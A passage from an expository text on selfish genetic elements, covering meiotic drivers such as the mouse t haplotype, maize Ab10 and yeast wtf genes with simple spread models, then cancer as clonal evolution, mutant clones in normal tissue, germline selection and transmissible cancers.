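3. Large centromeres gather more of the proteins that loosen attachments to the fibres. A large centromere that faces the edge easily comes loose and can reattach to the other half of the spindle.
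4. The cell divides. The half at the edge becomes a polar body, and the inner half stays in the egg.

*Meiosis and beyond* credits much of this account to Takashi Akera and colleagues, who found the chemical difference between the halves of the spindle. In *Spindle tubulin and MTOC asymmetries may explain meiotic drive in oocytes*, Wu, Lane and colleagues (2018) saw chromosome pairs with unequal centromeres rotate before division in the egg cells of hybrid mice. They also found more fibre material in the half of the spindle near the cell's edge, and their model explains the rotation by unequal forces on the two sides. Centromeres in different species can gather more of the loosening proteins in different ways. In earlier crosses, the two centromeres gathered unequal amounts of an enzyme called BUB1. In hybrids between *Mus musculus* and *Mus spretus*, they gather equal amounts, but the *spretus*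 centromere has a different shape, which gives BUB1 better access to the surrounding DNA, and it still gathers more of the loosening proteins (*Unravelling the mystery of female meiotic drive*).

In monkeyflower hybrids between *Mimulus guttatus* and *Mimulus nasutus*, a variant called D from the first species gets into 98% of the eggs. *Adaptations for centromere function in meiosis* links D to an unusually large centromere region. When these hybrids fertilise one another, about half of their offspring have one copy of D and half have two, because nearly every egg carries D but only about half the pollen does. Under normal inheritance, a quarter of the offspring would have no copy, half would have one and a quarter would have two.

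In maize, the driver is far from the centromere. Marcus Rhoades found in 1942 that about 75% of offspring inherited an abnormal form of chromosome 10, called Ab10, when it came through the egg, and the usual half did when it came through pollen. Ab10 carries large blocks of repeated DNA called knobs, as well as genes for motor proteins that pull the knobs along the spindle.

Hall and Dawe (2017), in *Modeling the Evolution of Female Meiotic Drive in Maize*, explain why the bias stops short of 100%. Before meiosis, each chromosome consists of two identical strands. If the abnormal and normal chromosomes exchange segments at a point between the centromere and the knob, each ends up with one knobbed strand and one plain strand. The first division separates the two chromosomes. In the second, the motor proteins pull the knobbed strands towards the outer ends of a row of four cells, and one of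 the outer cells becomes the egg. Without such an exchange, the knobbed strands stay together and reach the egg half the time. These exchanges happen in at most about two thirds of cases, so the highest possible transmission is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2, or 83%.

### Why drivers sit in inversions

The same exchange of segments can destroy a driver that consists of several genes. An exchange that separates the poison from the antidote produces one chromosome with only the poison, which kills the sperm that carries it, and another with only the antidote, which survives the poison but no longer drives. Segregation Distorter is vulnerable in the same way, because a chromosome that ends up with both its killer gene and a long Responder eliminates itself.

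Chromosomes rarely exchange segments successfully where one has an inversion, a stretch that has broken out and rejoined back to front, and the other does not. An inversion that covers both parts of a driver therefore keeps them together, and it spreads with the driver because it prevents the losses that occur when the parts are separated. Drivers in maize, mice, fruit flies and the bread mould *Neurospora* have all acquired inversions independently, according to Presgraves and colleagues. The *t* haplotype in mice has five.

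But the inversions also make the driver more harmful. Exchange normally allows selection to remove a bad mutation while keeping the genes around it. In an inversion, the mutation stays attached to the driver. A mutation that is harmful only in double dose does almost no harm while the driver is rare, because very few individuals inherit two copies. Navarro-Dominguez, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Epistatic selection on a selfish Segregation Distorter supergene*, studied the harmful mutations that build up in this way on Segregation Distorter chromosomes. Most *t* haplotypes carry at least one mutation that kills embryos with two copies of the same *t* haplotype. Males with two different *t* haplotypes survive but are sterile.

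The *wtf* genes don't need an inversion to keep the poison and the antidote together, because almost the same stretch of DNA encodes both and recombination can hardly separate them.

### When a driver can spread

Hickey's argument about transposons needs only one change to cover drivers, because a driver need not reach all of its carrier's offspring. Let *k* be the fraction of the surviving offspring that inherit it, and *s*, as before, the fraction of offspring a carrier loses. While the driver is rare, each carrier leaves 2*k*(1 − *s*) carriers, and the driver spreads if

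2*k*(1 − *s*) > 1.

Fair meiosis has *k* = ½, and Hickey's transposon has *k* = 1. If a driver works in only one sex, *k* is the average of its transmission through mothers and through fathers. Hall and Dawe's maize model treats transmission through mothers and fathers separately, with its own loss of fitness for each, but it reduces to this condition when the two losses are equal.

| Driver | Through mothers | Through fathers | Average *k* | Cost that stops it spreading when rare |
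|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ab10 in maize | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 20% |
| *t* haplotype in mice | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.725 | 31% |
| D in hybrid monkeyflowers | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 32% |
| Hickey's transposon | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

Killing rivals does not by itself satisfy the condition. If a yeast gene kills the two spores that lack it, all the survivors carry it, but there are only half as many of them. *Diverse mating phenotypes impact the spread of wtf meiotic drivers* uses a model in which *wtf4* reaches 98% of the surviving spores and cells with one copy have a fitness of 0.51. Multiplying 2 × 0.98 × 0.51 gives almost 1, which means the gene leaves about as many copies as it would have without killing any spores.

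A spore killer can still spread once it is fairly common, because killing rival spores raises its share of the survivors. With perfect killing and random mating, a killer at frequency *p* reaches *p* / [1 − *p*(1 − *p*)] in the next generation. From 1% it reaches only 1.01%, but from 50% it reaches 67%. In laboratory populations, *wtf4* spread faster when yeast strains mated at random than in strains whose cells can mate with their own close relatives, since matings between relatives produce fewer cells that carry both the driver and a rival. The random-mating populations followed the model for about six generations and then departed from it, possibly because the cells were losing the fluorescent markers used to count them.

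A male animal can tolerate the loss of half his gametes better than a yeast cell can, because he makes far more sperm than there are eggs. The loss may not reduce his number of offspring at all, as long as no other male's sperm are present.

To study what happens after a driver enters a population, Hall and Dawe also drew hundreds of thousands of random combinations of drive strength and reductions in fitness. In the general case, the driver could invade in only about 6% of them. If it harmed only carriers with two copies, it always invaded, and in about 98.5% of cases it settled at an intermediate frequency. If every reduction in fitness was below 10%, it usually spread until it had replaced every other variant. Its drive then can't be detected within the population, because there is no second variant to compare it with. Presgraves and colleagues argue that drive is more common than geneticists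 used to think, partly because such drivers go unnoticed until someone crosses two populations or species. The well-known drivers may therefore be unusually harmful.

### The missing *t* haplotypes

The *t* haplotype should settle at an intermediate frequency, since it drives in males but is lethal in two copies. *Male Segregation Ratio Advantage as a Factor in Maintaining Lethal Alleles* (Bruck, 1957) introduced a simple model for calculating that frequency, which assumes a very large population that mates at random.

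Let *H* be the share of adults that carry *t*. They all have just one copy, because embryos with two die. If carrier males transmit *t* at rate *m* and females at ½, then *t* is in a fraction *mH* of the sperm and *H*/2 of the eggs. A fraction *mH*²/2 of embryos receive it from both parents and die, while *mH* + *H*/2 − *mH*² receive it from one. At equilibrium, the share of carriers among the survivors equals their share among the parents:

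(*mH* + *H*/2 − *mH*²) / (1 − *mH*²/2) = *H*,

which gives

*H* = 1 − √[(1 − *m*)/*m*].

With *m* = 0.95, carriers make up 77% of adults. Half of their copies of chromosome 17 are *t*, so the frequency of *t* is about 0.385. At that frequency, 28% of all embryos die. With *m* = 0.9, the frequency of *t* is 0.33.

Wild mice have far fewer. Surveys on several continents usually find frequencies between 0.05 and 0.15, so some 10% to 30% of mice are carriers. Biologists have offered several explanations for the gap:

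- **Small, isolated groups.** Chance can remove *t* from small groups, but surveys have found lower frequencies in larger populations.
- **Costs in single dose.** Carriers might be less healthy or fertile. The evidence on survival conflicts, and in a population near Zurich that Manser and colleagues followed, female carriers lived longer than other females.
- **Female choice.** In a Y-shaped maze, female carriers spent more time near the smell of normal males than near that of carriers. Whether they also choose their mates in this way is unclear.
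- **Suppressor genes.** Mutations elsewhere in the genome could restore fair transmission. They seem to be rare in wild mice.
- **Multiple mating.** If a female mates with two males, a carrier's sperm must compete with a normal male's, and a carrier has fewer working sperm.

The Zurich mice provide the best test of whether multiple mating keeps *t* rare, because researchers sampled nearly every pup. Twelve mice, four of them carrying *t*, founded the population in a barn in 2002. Among 3,126 pups born between 2006 and 2010, 11.8% were carriers, whereas the model without multiple mating predicted 66%. In *Polyandry blocks gene drive in a wild house mouse population*, Manser, König and Lindholm (2020) found that 47% of 682 litters had more than one father. Some matings leave no pups, so they estimated that a higher share of females, about 61%, had mated with several males.

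The loss of normal sperm is too small to account for the decline. If a carrier has 56% as many working sperm as a normal male, he should father about 36% of the pups when the two compete. In laboratory matings, carriers fathered only 11%, which suggests that the poison also harms the *t* sperm it is supposed to spare.

The 11% figure shows how multiple mating changes the invasion condition. A rare *t* leaves ½ copy through females, and it would leave 0.9 through males if each female had one mate. Suppose that a fraction *ψ* of females mate with two males. A carrier then fathers 1 − 0.774*ψ* times as many offspring as a normal male, because in each shared litter he gets 11.3% instead of half. The *t* haplotype can increase only if

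0.5 + 0.9(1 − 0.774*ψ*) > 1,

that is, if *ψ* is below about 57%. The fuller model of Manser and colleagues puts the limit at 58%. Their estimate for the barn, 61%, is just above it, so the model predicts that *t* will eventually disappear there.

The margin is narrow, and the uncertainty ranges overlap (52% to 74% for the limit, 56% to 66% for the barn), so the data don't exclude a population in which *t* persists. The case for multiple mating as the main cause rests more on the wide gap between 11.8% and 66%, and on carriers doing as well as other males when they had a female to themselves. Multiple mating might also explain why larger populations have fewer *t* haplotypes, because females in the barn had more mates when it was more crowded.

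Segregation Distorter is rare too, at 1% to 5% in most places. *Large-Scale Selective Sweep among Segregation Distorter Chromosomes in African Populations* lists what holds it back: many males with two copies are sterile, carriers have fewer sperm, the inversions accumulate harmful mutations, and other genes suppress the driver. The 2025 study of Segregation Distorter gives most weight to suppression by other genes in the natural population it examined.

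### Drivers on sex chromosomes

A driver on a sex chromosome can do much greater damage, as the biologist W. D. Hamilton pointed out in 1967. In mammals and flies, females have two X chromosomes and males have an X and a Y, so the father's sperm determines the sex of the young. If a Y chromosome disables all the sperm that carry an X, its carrier has only sons, who all inherit the driving Y.

Suppose there are 1,000 males and 1,000 females, every female leaves two surviving offspring, and one male has a driving Y. Each generation, the number of driving Y chromosomes doubles relative to normal ones. After ten generations, half of the males carry the driver and only about 410 females remain. After 14 generations, one or two females remain, and the population dies out. No carrier has fewer offspring than a normal male in any generation, but the driver harms the population by reducing the number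 of females.

A driving X spreads more slowly because it gains an advantage only in males and spends more of its time in females. Under the same assumptions, it increases by about 28% per generation when rare. The population at first has more females than usual and may even grow, but eventually there are too few males to fertilise them. *Novel stressors and trait variation determine X-linked meiotic drive frequency* (2025) notes that early models predicted this kind of extinction.

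The geneticist Terrence Lyttle tested Hamilton's argument in the 1970s. He attached Segregation Distorter to the Y chromosome of *Drosophila melanogaster*, and these males had almost only sons. Caged populations of these flies went extinct.

Wild populations often persist despite carrying sex-chromosome drivers. In *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, an X chromosome called Sex Ratio kills sperm that carry a Y, and geneticists have found no suppressor for it despite extensive searches. Females of this species usually mate with several males. *Ancient gene drives* reports that males with the driver transfer fewer sperm and do poorly against rivals, although females do not seem to avoid them as mates.

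Since the driver leaves a mother with few sons in a population where males are scarce, selection might favour females that mate again. In laboratory populations that contained the driver, females evolved to remate more often (*Thirty Years of the Biology of Spermatozoa*, 2026). *Does polyandry control population sex ratio via regulation of a selfish gene?* (Price, Bretman and colleagues, 2014) found that in the wild, the tendency to remate is partly inherited and varies with latitude, and that the driver is rarer where females remate more. Other things also vary with latitude, so this is weaker evidence than the laboratory experiment. The Zurich mice showed no such evolution. A female's tendency to have litters by several fathers was barely heritable, and the researchers found no sign that selection favoured it. With so few carriers left, though, only about 1% of matings would have paired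 two of them, which may be too few to detect any benefit.

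## Cancer: cells that outgrow their neighbours

Transposons and meiotic drivers spread by reaching more of the next generation of organisms, whereas cancer cells multiply inside a single body, usually over decades, and almost always die with it. A *clone* is all the cells descended from one cell within a body. A cancer is a clone that keeps growing where healthy cells would stop and invades other tissue.

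### Clonal evolution

In 1976 the American cancer researcher Peter Nowell proposed, in *The Clonal Evolution of Tumor Cell Populations*, that tumours evolve by selection among cells. On his account, most tumours begin when a mutation lets one cell multiply faster than its neighbours. As its descendants multiply, some mutate again. Most new mutations do nothing or harm the cell, but occasionally one lets a cell multiply faster than the rest of the tumour, and that cell's descendants take over. Because the mutations differ from one tumour to the next, Nowell thought each patient's cancer might need its own treatment, and that even then a resistant line of cells might emerge.

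In cancer research, a driver mutation is one that gives a cell an advantage over its neighbours (the term is unrelated to meiotic drive). Other mutations are called passengers.

An older argument that cancer requires several mutations comes from the ages at which people get it. In the 1950s, Peter Armitage and Richard Doll proposed that a cell becomes cancerous only after six or seven events (recounted in Lawson, Abascal and colleagues, *Somatic mutation and selection at population scale*, 2025). Suppose a cell acquires each of *k* necessary mutations at a small constant rate *u* per year. By age *t*, the chance that it has a particular one is about *ut*, and the chance that it has them all is about (*ut*)^*k*. New cancers then appear at a rate proportional to *t*^(*k*−1). With six mutations, the rate rises with the fifth power of age, so an 80-year-old is 32 times as likely as a 40-year-old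 to develop the cancer in a given year.

This calculation leaves out the clone's growth between mutations, which had a large effect on cancer incidence in later models that included it. If early mutations make a clone larger, more cells can acquire the next mutation, so fewer mutations are needed to produce the same steep rise in incidence with age.

### How cells escape control

A healthy cell divides, matures or dies depending on signals from other cells and its own internal checks. In 2000 the cancer researchers Douglas Hanahan and Robert Weinberg listed six capabilities that a cell must acquire to become cancerous, and in 2011 they added four more. The book chapter *Cancer as a Form of Runaway Polarization* describes all ten. Some, such as attracting new blood vessels, matter mostly once a tumour is large, while others give a clone an advantage much earlier.

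Cells normally divide only when a growth signal arrives from outside. RAS proteins pass the signal on inside the cell, and certain mutations lock them in the active state, so the cell divides without a signal. Genes that promote cancer when too active are called oncogenes, and a mutation in one of the cell's two copies is often enough to have this effect.

Cells can also fail to die. The gene *TP53* encodes p53, a protein that stops a cell with damaged DNA from dividing or triggers its death. Without working p53, such a cell can survive and divide, and its descendants accumulate more damage.

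In the skin and the oesophagus, a clone can grow because its cells fail to mature. The dividing cells lie in the bottom layer of the tissue, and some of their daughters mature, stop dividing and move up to the surface, which sheds them. The gene *NOTCH1* encodes a receptor whose signal helps cells to mature. When a cell loses *NOTCH1*, more of its daughters stay in the bottom layer and keep dividing.

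A tumour also has to avoid the immune system. Cells display fragments of their own proteins on their surface, attached to HLA molecules, and immune cells can kill a cell that displays abnormal fragments. Some tumour cells stop making HLA molecules, so they no longer display the fragments.

*TP53* and *NOTCH1* are tumour suppressor genes, so losing them helps a clone to grow. One working copy is often enough to control a cell's growth, so a cell usually has to lose both copies to escape that control. In 1971 the geneticist Alfred Knudson used this idea to explain retinoblastoma, a childhood eye cancer. Children who inherit one broken copy of the gene often develop tumours in both eyes, because a single further mutation in any retinal cell can start one. In other children, two mutations have to occur in the same cell, and they usually develop only one tumour.

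### A clone that grows by 10% a year

A small advantage takes a long time to produce a large clone. If a clone grows by 10% a year, its size after *t* years is its starting size times 1.1^*t*. It doubles when 1.1^*t* = 2, which gives

*t* = ln 2 / ln 1.1 = 0.693 / 0.0953 ≈ 7.3 years.

A mutant cell that starts such a clone when a person is 20 has about 117 descendants when that person is 70. The clone would need 217 years to reach roughly a billion cells, the number in a tumour about a centimetre across.

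The 10% advantage matters more because it raises the chance of a second driver mutation. Over those 50 years, the clone accumulates about 1,220 cell-years of life, against 50 for a cell that only replaces itself. If mutations arise at the same rate in every cell, a second driver mutation is about 24 times as likely in the growing clone. If that mutation makes the cells double every three months, a single cell with both mutations can produce a billion cells in about seven and a half years.

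These figures are averages, and many single mutant cells disappear early because their daughters happen to mature or die. Steady growth also requires space, so a clone in a tissue of fixed size can grow only if neighbouring clones shrink.

### Detecting selection in DNA

A mutation may be common in a tissue because it helps cells multiply, or only because it happens often. To tell which, researchers compare mutations that change a protein with those that do not.

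A cell reads a gene's DNA in groups of three letters, each of which specifies one building block of the protein. Several groups can specify the same building block. For example, GAA and GAG both specify glutamic acid, so a change from one to the other is synonymous and leaves the protein unchanged. A change from GAA to GTA is a missense mutation, which replaces the glutamic acid with valine. A change from GAA to TAA is a truncating mutation, which ends the protein at that point.

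Synonymous mutations usually make no difference to the cell, so researchers use their number to estimate how often the gene mutates. They then calculate how many protein-changing mutations to expect without selection, allowing for the gene's sequence and the kinds of DNA change most common in the tissue. The ratio of observed to expected protein-changing mutations is called dN/dS. A ratio of 1 gives no sign of selection, a higher ratio means that cells with protein-changing mutations have done better than others, and a lower ratio means they have done worse.

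Suppose a set of genes has 100 synonymous mutations, which implies 250 protein-changing ones without selection. Researchers find 550, so the ratio of observed to expected is 2.2. Selection accounts for the extra 300, or 55% of the total, although the method does not identify which 300. The method also assumes that synonymous mutations are neutral, but a few are not. Lawson and colleagues found selection on some synonymous changes in *TP53* and *NOTCH1* that probably disrupt how the cell processes the gene's RNA.

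Martincorena, Raine and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Patterns of Selection in Cancer and Somatic Tissues*, applied this method to 7,664 tumours of 29 types. They estimated that a tumour carries on average about four driver mutations that change one letter of protein-coding DNA. Selection had removed fewer than one single-letter coding mutation per tumour, probably in part because cells have a second copy of most genes.

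### Mutant clones in normal tissue

Driver mutations also occur outside tumours. In *High burden and pervasive positive selection of somatic mutations*, Martincorena, Roshan and colleagues (2015) studied normal-looking eyelid skin from four people aged 55 to 73 who had had surgery for drooping eyelids. They cut 234 samples of about 1 to 5 square millimetres and sequenced 74 cancer genes in each. Reading every position about 500 times on average let them detect a mutation in as few as 1% of a sample's cells.

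They found 3,760 mutations, mostly of the kinds that sunlight causes. Six genes, including *NOTCH1* and *TP53*, had more protein-changing mutations than expected. Between 18% and 32% of the cells carried a driver mutation. The cells averaged 0.27 driver mutations each, compared with 2.7 per tumour in squamous cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. If driver mutations were scattered independently, about 76% of cells would have none, 21% would have one and 3% would have more.

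Skin might have been a special case because it is exposed to sunlight, so Martincorena, Fowler and colleagues examined the oesophagus in *Somatic mutant clones colonize the human esophagus with age* (2018). They took 844 samples, about 17 square centimetres in all, from nine deceased organ donors aged 20 to 75. None had known oesophageal disease, and the samples looked normal under a microscope.

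The cells had about a tenth as many mutations as sun-exposed skin cells, but more of them were driver mutations. Fourteen genes were under positive selection. Over all 74 genes studied, dN/dS was about 2.2 for missense mutations and 8.6 for truncating ones, so selection accounted for about 55% of the missense mutations and 88% of the truncating ones. Cells with *NOTCH1* mutations covered 1% to 6% of the tissue in the three donors under 40, but 30% to 80% in five of the six older donors. In many samples, cells had also lost the working copy of the gene, often by replacing the part of the chromosome that carried it with a duplicate of the same part from the other chromosome.

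Both studies had few donors, and their method missed very small clones. Lawson and colleagues used a method that sequences both strands of each DNA molecule and counts a mutation only if it appears on both. With fewer than five errors per billion letters, it can detect a mutation in a single cell. They analysed cheek swabs from 1,042 volunteers in a British twin registry, aged 21 to 91, and found 46 genes under positive selection and more than 62,000 driver mutations. An earlier analysis of more than 7,500 tumours found about 15,000 driver mutations. In older volunteers, 10% to 20% of cheek cells carried a driver mutation.

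There were enough mutations to detect selection against them too. In 17 genes that cells need to survive, truncating mutations were about 31% rarer than expected. Smokers had more mutations overall, and more *NOTCH1* clones than this increase would predict. Smoke may therefore change which cells do best, as well as damaging DNA, although the study shows only a correlation.

Driver mutations are less common in the stomach. *The somatic mutation landscape of normal gastric epithelium* (2025) estimates that mutant clones cover about 8% of the stomach lining by age 60, and more in people with severe chronic inflammation.

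Clone size alone is weak evidence of selection. Schenck, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Homeostasis limits keratinocyte evolution*, simulated the outer layer of human skin and found that many large clones might simply have started earlier in life. But an early start doesn't explain a surplus of protein-changing mutations relative to synonymous ones, because both kinds can occur early. However, the surplus doesn't show whether the mutant cells expand quickly or are only less likely to disappear.

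### Why most mutant clones never become cancers

In the oesophagus, *NOTCH1* mutations aren't more common in cancers than in normal tissue. We would expect them to be if driver mutations always moved cells towards cancer.

| Tissue and gene | Normal cells with a mutation | Cancers with a mutation |
|---|---|---|
| Skin, *NOTCH1* | 14–21% | 60% |
| Oesophagus, *NOTCH1* | 25–42% | about 10% |
| Oesophagus, *TP53* | 5–10% | over 90% |
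| Mouth, *NOTCH1* (ages 65–85) | about 10% | 16% |
| Mouth, *TP53* (ages 65–85) | about 3% | 69% |

The cancers are squamous cell carcinomas, and the last two rows include other cancers of the head and neck. If a third of normal oesophagus cells and a tenth of cancers have a *NOTCH1* mutation, a cell with the mutation is about a quarter as likely to start a cancer as a cell without it. If 10% of normal cells and 90% of cancers have a *TP53* mutation, a cell with that mutation is about 80 times as likely to start a cancer. The *TP53* figure is an upper estimate, because some cancers may acquire the mutation after they have begun to grow.

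Experiments in mice, reported in *Notch1 mutations drive clonal expansion in normal esophageal epithelium* (Abby, Dentro and colleagues, 2023), support the unusual role of *NOTCH1*. The same mutations that help clones spread in the normal oesophagus impaired tumour growth. A mutation that helps cells at one stage may therefore hinder them later. *Somatic mutation and clonal expansions in human tissues* (Martincorena, 2019) suggests that treatments could one day favour harmless clones so that they displace the dangerous ones.

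The largest clones are not necessarily the most dangerous. In the eyelid study, clones with synonymous mutations averaged 0.15 square millimetres, compared with 0.33 for *TP53* and 0.69 for *FGFR3*. But *FGFR3* mutations are common in seborrhoeic keratoses, skin growths that never become invasive.

Competition between clones also limits their growth. The number of dividing cells in the bottom layer of skin stays about the same, so a clone can spread only by displacing its neighbours. *The dynamics of mutational selection in cutaneous squamous carcinogenesis* (2026) calls this a "zero sum game". A mutant has an advantage over normal cells but may have none over the mutants it meets later. *p53 mutation in normal esophagus promotes multiple stages of carcinogenesis* (2022) reports that such competition holds back p53-mutant clones in mice.

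Biologists first described cell competition as something that benefits the organism. In 1975 Ginés Morata and Pedro Ripoll studied *Minute*, a mutation that slows cell division in fruit flies. Flies with the mutation in every cell develop slowly but survive. When *Minute* cells grow beside normal cells in the same fly, the normal cells replace them. This removes weak cells, but the same process lets mutant cells spread if they outcompete normal ones, whether or not the body benefits.

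The cheek swabs show that growth slows. The share of mutant cells in the mouth increases roughly in a straight line with age as new small clones appear, while the largest clone in each person grows slowly or stops growing. Steady growth of 10% a year would produce an ever steeper curve. Blood comes closer to that curve, because both the share of mutant cells and the size of the largest clone increase almost exponentially with age. Lawson and colleagues think the small size of clones in solid tissue must be a major barrier to cancer, but what limits them remains unclear.

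Some mutations also help a cell only in a tumour. Many head and neck cancers have lost genes involved in immune recognition, such as *HLA-A* and *B2M*, but these genes show little or no selection in the normal mouth. The tumour suppressor gene *CDKN2A* is mutated in about 31% of squamous cell carcinomas of the skin, but had only three mutations in the 234 samples of the eyelid study. Many cancers also gain or lose whole chromosomes, whereas most normal cells in the tissues studied so far have the usual number. Martincorena suggests that changes of this kind may be the step towards cancer that most clones never take.

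### Selection in the testis

In the testis, competition between cells can affect the next generation. The stem cells that produce sperm divide throughout a man's adult life. If a mutation makes one of them more likely to replace itself, its descendants spread along the tube it lies in, and the man produces more sperm with the mutation.

Geneticists had identified 13 genes in which this happens. Mutations in any of them can cause severe developmental disorders, some of which are up to 1,000 times as common at birth as the ordinary mutation rate would predict. One of the genes is *FGFR3*, which was behind the largest clones in the eyelid study. Mutations in it cause achondroplasia, the most common form of dwarfism.

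Neville, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sperm sequencing reveals extensive positive selection in the male germline*, used the two-strand method on 81 semen samples from men aged 24 to 75. They sequenced cancer-related genes in all the samples and every protein-coding gene in 38. Across all genes, dN/dS was 1.07, so selection accounted for about 6.5% of the protein-changing mutations. They found 40 genes under positive selection, 31 of them new. Earlier studies had found selection only for mutations that make a protein more active, but in 30 of the new genes the favoured mutations disable the protein.

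Neville and colleagues then estimated the share of sperm with a mutation likely to cause disease. It was 2% at age 30 and 4.5% at age 70, compared with the 0.73% and 1.6% they would expect without selection. In men over 50, the figure was 3% to 5%. Known driver mutations explained about a third of the affected sperm, and the ordinary mutation rate explained another third. The remaining third had no clear explanation, which suggests that more genes are involved.

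These measurements are of sperm, so the effect on children is uncertain. Some of the mutations may prevent fertilisation or end the pregnancy, and most fathers are younger than the men in the study. For some disorders, though, the higher rates at birth confirm that favoured mutations reach children.

Unlike a meiotic driver, the favoured mutation gains its advantage only in the man in whom it arises. A son who inherits it carries it in every cell, including all the stem cells in his testes, so it gives none of them an advantage over the others, and he passes it to about half of his children. It still harms those children, so selection removes it. Sperm carry more disabling mutations than expected in 31 of the genes under selection. In the general population, 27 of those genes have fewer disabling mutations than expected. The other four have more, probably because new mutations enter the population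 faster than selection removes them.

### Cancers that outlive their hosts

An ordinary tumour dies with its host. A few cancers outlive their hosts because their cells can move to another animal and grow there. *Cancer as a Form of Runaway Polarization* mentions cases in dogs, Tasmanian devils and some sea animals. In humans such transfers are extremely rare, and doctors have seen them only in people with altered immune systems.

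The canine transmissible venereal tumour passes between dogs when they mate. The tumours share mutations that their hosts lack, so they all descend from one animal, which lived several thousand years ago. Adrian Baez-Ortega and colleagues compared the protein-coding DNA of 546 of these tumours in *Somatic evolution and global expansion of an ancient transmissible cancer lineage* (2019). They found little evidence of continuing positive selection, and they detected selection against mutations in essential genes only. Most differences between the tumours seem to be due to chance, and the lineage probably acquired its main advantages early.

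Tasmanian devils have two transmissible cancers, which spread when the animals bite each other's faces. Both usually kill the host. In *The evolution of two transmissible cancers in Tasmanian devils* (2023), Maximilian Stammnitz and colleagues sequenced 78 tumours of one kind and 41 of the other. They estimated that the first cancer arose in about 1986 and the second in about 2011. Several genes, including *MGA*, showed plausible signs of positive selection, but none did so in both cancers. The tumours may therefore still be adapting, although the evidence is modest.

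Such comparisons could miss important changes, because they look mainly at mutations that alter genes. In the older devil cancer, cells avoid the immune system partly by turning down the genes for their equivalent of human HLA, without losing those genes, which leaves fewer of the molecules on the cell surface. The dN/dS ratio would not detect this change.

### Cancer as cheating, and rival explanations

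In 2015 the biologist Athena Aktipis and colleagues described cancer as a breakdown of cooperation. They proposed that a many-celled organism needs its cells to limit their growth, die when they should, divide up the work, share resources, and maintain their common surroundings. Cancer cells violate all five requirements. Aktipis and colleagues call this "cheating", meaning that the cells benefit from the cooperation of others without contributing.

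The account explains why very different mutations produce similar diseases. It also fits later studies, cited in *Cancer as a Form of Runaway Polarization*, which found that cancers tend to alter the genes that many-celled life depends on. The word "defection" fits most clones in normal tissue less well. A *NOTCH1* clone crowds out its neighbours, but if the oesophagus works as well as before, the clone has not defected in the sense used here. Whether such clones harm the body is uncertain. In their oesophagus study, Martincorena and colleagues point out that these mutations can spread whether or not they harm the organism, and suggest that they may contribute to ageing.

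Cheating can also occur inside a tumour. Marco Archetti and colleagues grew two types of pancreatic cancer cell together, one that makes a growth factor and one that only uses it, and reported in 2015 that both types can persist. The conflict resembles the one between producers and non-producers in the bacterial experiment by Chuang et al.

The biologists Carlos Sonnenschein and Ana Soto argue that cells multiply by default, and that cancer results when the interactions that hold a tissue together break down. They reject the idea that cancer starts with a mutant cell and regard mutations as mostly a by-product. Their main evidence is a rat experiment published in 2004. Mammary glands contain epithelial cells, which form the milk ducts, and supporting tissue called stroma. The researchers exposed one or the other to a chemical that causes cancer and then combined them. Tumours formed only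 when the stroma had been exposed, whether or not the epithelial cells had been.

The experiment is good evidence that surrounding tissue can promote cancer, but it doesn't show that mutations are unimportant. Children who inherit a broken copy of the retinoblastoma gene have a very high risk of that cancer. Sonnenschein and Soto classify such inherited cancers as errors of development, but that doesn't explain chronic myeloid leukaemia, which begins when two chromosomes in a blood stem cell exchange pieces and create a fused gene. The protein made from this gene keeps the cells dividing. The drug imatinib blocks the protein and controls the disease in most patients. When the disease returns, the cells often have a new mutation that prevents the drug from binding. It is hard to see why this would happen if the mutations were a by-product, or why tumours would have a surplus of protein-changing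 mutations without selection on mutant cells. Surrounding tissue and inflammation may matter because they change which cells survive and multiply best.

In 2011 the physicist Paul Davies and the astrobiologist Charles Lineweaver argued for another view of cancer, in which tumours reactivate an ancient genetic program from the time when cells lived alone or in loose groups. The main evidence is that older genes, shared with single-celled organisms, are often more active in tumours than genes that evolved with many-celled life. According to a digest in eLife, Trigos and colleagues analysed tumours from more than 9,000 patients and found that small mutations often affected genes that coordinate the old genes with the newer ones, while the loss or duplication of whole genes was more common among the old or new genes themselves.

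This pattern doesn't require an ancestral program. Cell-division machinery is older than the controls that multicellular organisms added to it, so it keeps running when those controls break. Clonal evolution predicts the same result. Tumours also depend on abilities that no single-celled ancestor had, such as attracting blood vessels.

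## How organisms keep their parts in check

Most genes and cells never spread at the organism's expense. *The resolution of evolutionary conflicts within species* (Ågren, Arnqvist and Rowe, 2024) argues that genomes and bodies could hardly work as well as they do unless something resolved or softened the conflicts inside them. Part of the explanation is that organisms reproduce in a way that leaves most genes and cells unable to gain separately from the organism. When a part does gain separately, mutations elsewhere in the genome can stop it, as the piRNA defence stops transposons.

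### Growing from a single cell

Nearly every animal begins as one fertilised egg, although some, such as sponges and corals, can also grow from a piece of their parent. The number of founding cells determines how much variation a new body contains. If each new group starts with *n* random cells from a large mixed population, Frank's fraction *r*, the share of the variation that lies between groups, is 1/*n*. With ten founders, selection among groups has a weight of 0.1 and selection within groups 0.9. With one founder, *r* is 1, and the group's cells are genetically identical, so selection can't favour one over another until new mutations arise.

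Suppose an animal reproduces asexually, and a fifth of the cells that can found its offspring carry a mutation that makes cells multiply faster but weakens the body. If each offspring grows from a clump of ten cells, about 89% of the clumps contain at least one mutant, and in almost all of those the mutants can grow at the expense of normal cells. If each offspring grows from one cell, 80% have no mutants and 20% consist entirely of them. The all-mutant offspring have no normal cells to outgrow and suffer the full harm of the mutation, so they leave fewer offspring than their normal siblings.

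The soil amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* forms a body by gathering separate cells, so researchers can test what happens when those cells are unrelated. When the amoebae starve, thousands of them crawl into a heap and form a stalk with spores on top, and about a fifth of the cells die making the stalk. In 2011 Jennie Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues reported that when they repeatedly mixed unrelated cells, mutants evolved that exploited the others and could stop bodies from forming altogether. They also measured how often such mutants arise, and concluded that the mutants are too rare to spread when a body's cells are close relatives.

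Starting from a single cell does not prevent mutations later in life, so clones like those in the oesophagus still appear with age. But a child doesn't inherit its parent's mix of clones, because it also starts from one cell.

### A separate germline

In most animals, only germline mutations can reach a child, so a tumour that evades the immune system in one person can't pass that ability on to tumours in that person's children. Each new cancer has to start from a normal cell and acquire its driver mutations within one lifetime. The genes that restrain cells do pass from parent to child, so selection can improve them over millions of years.

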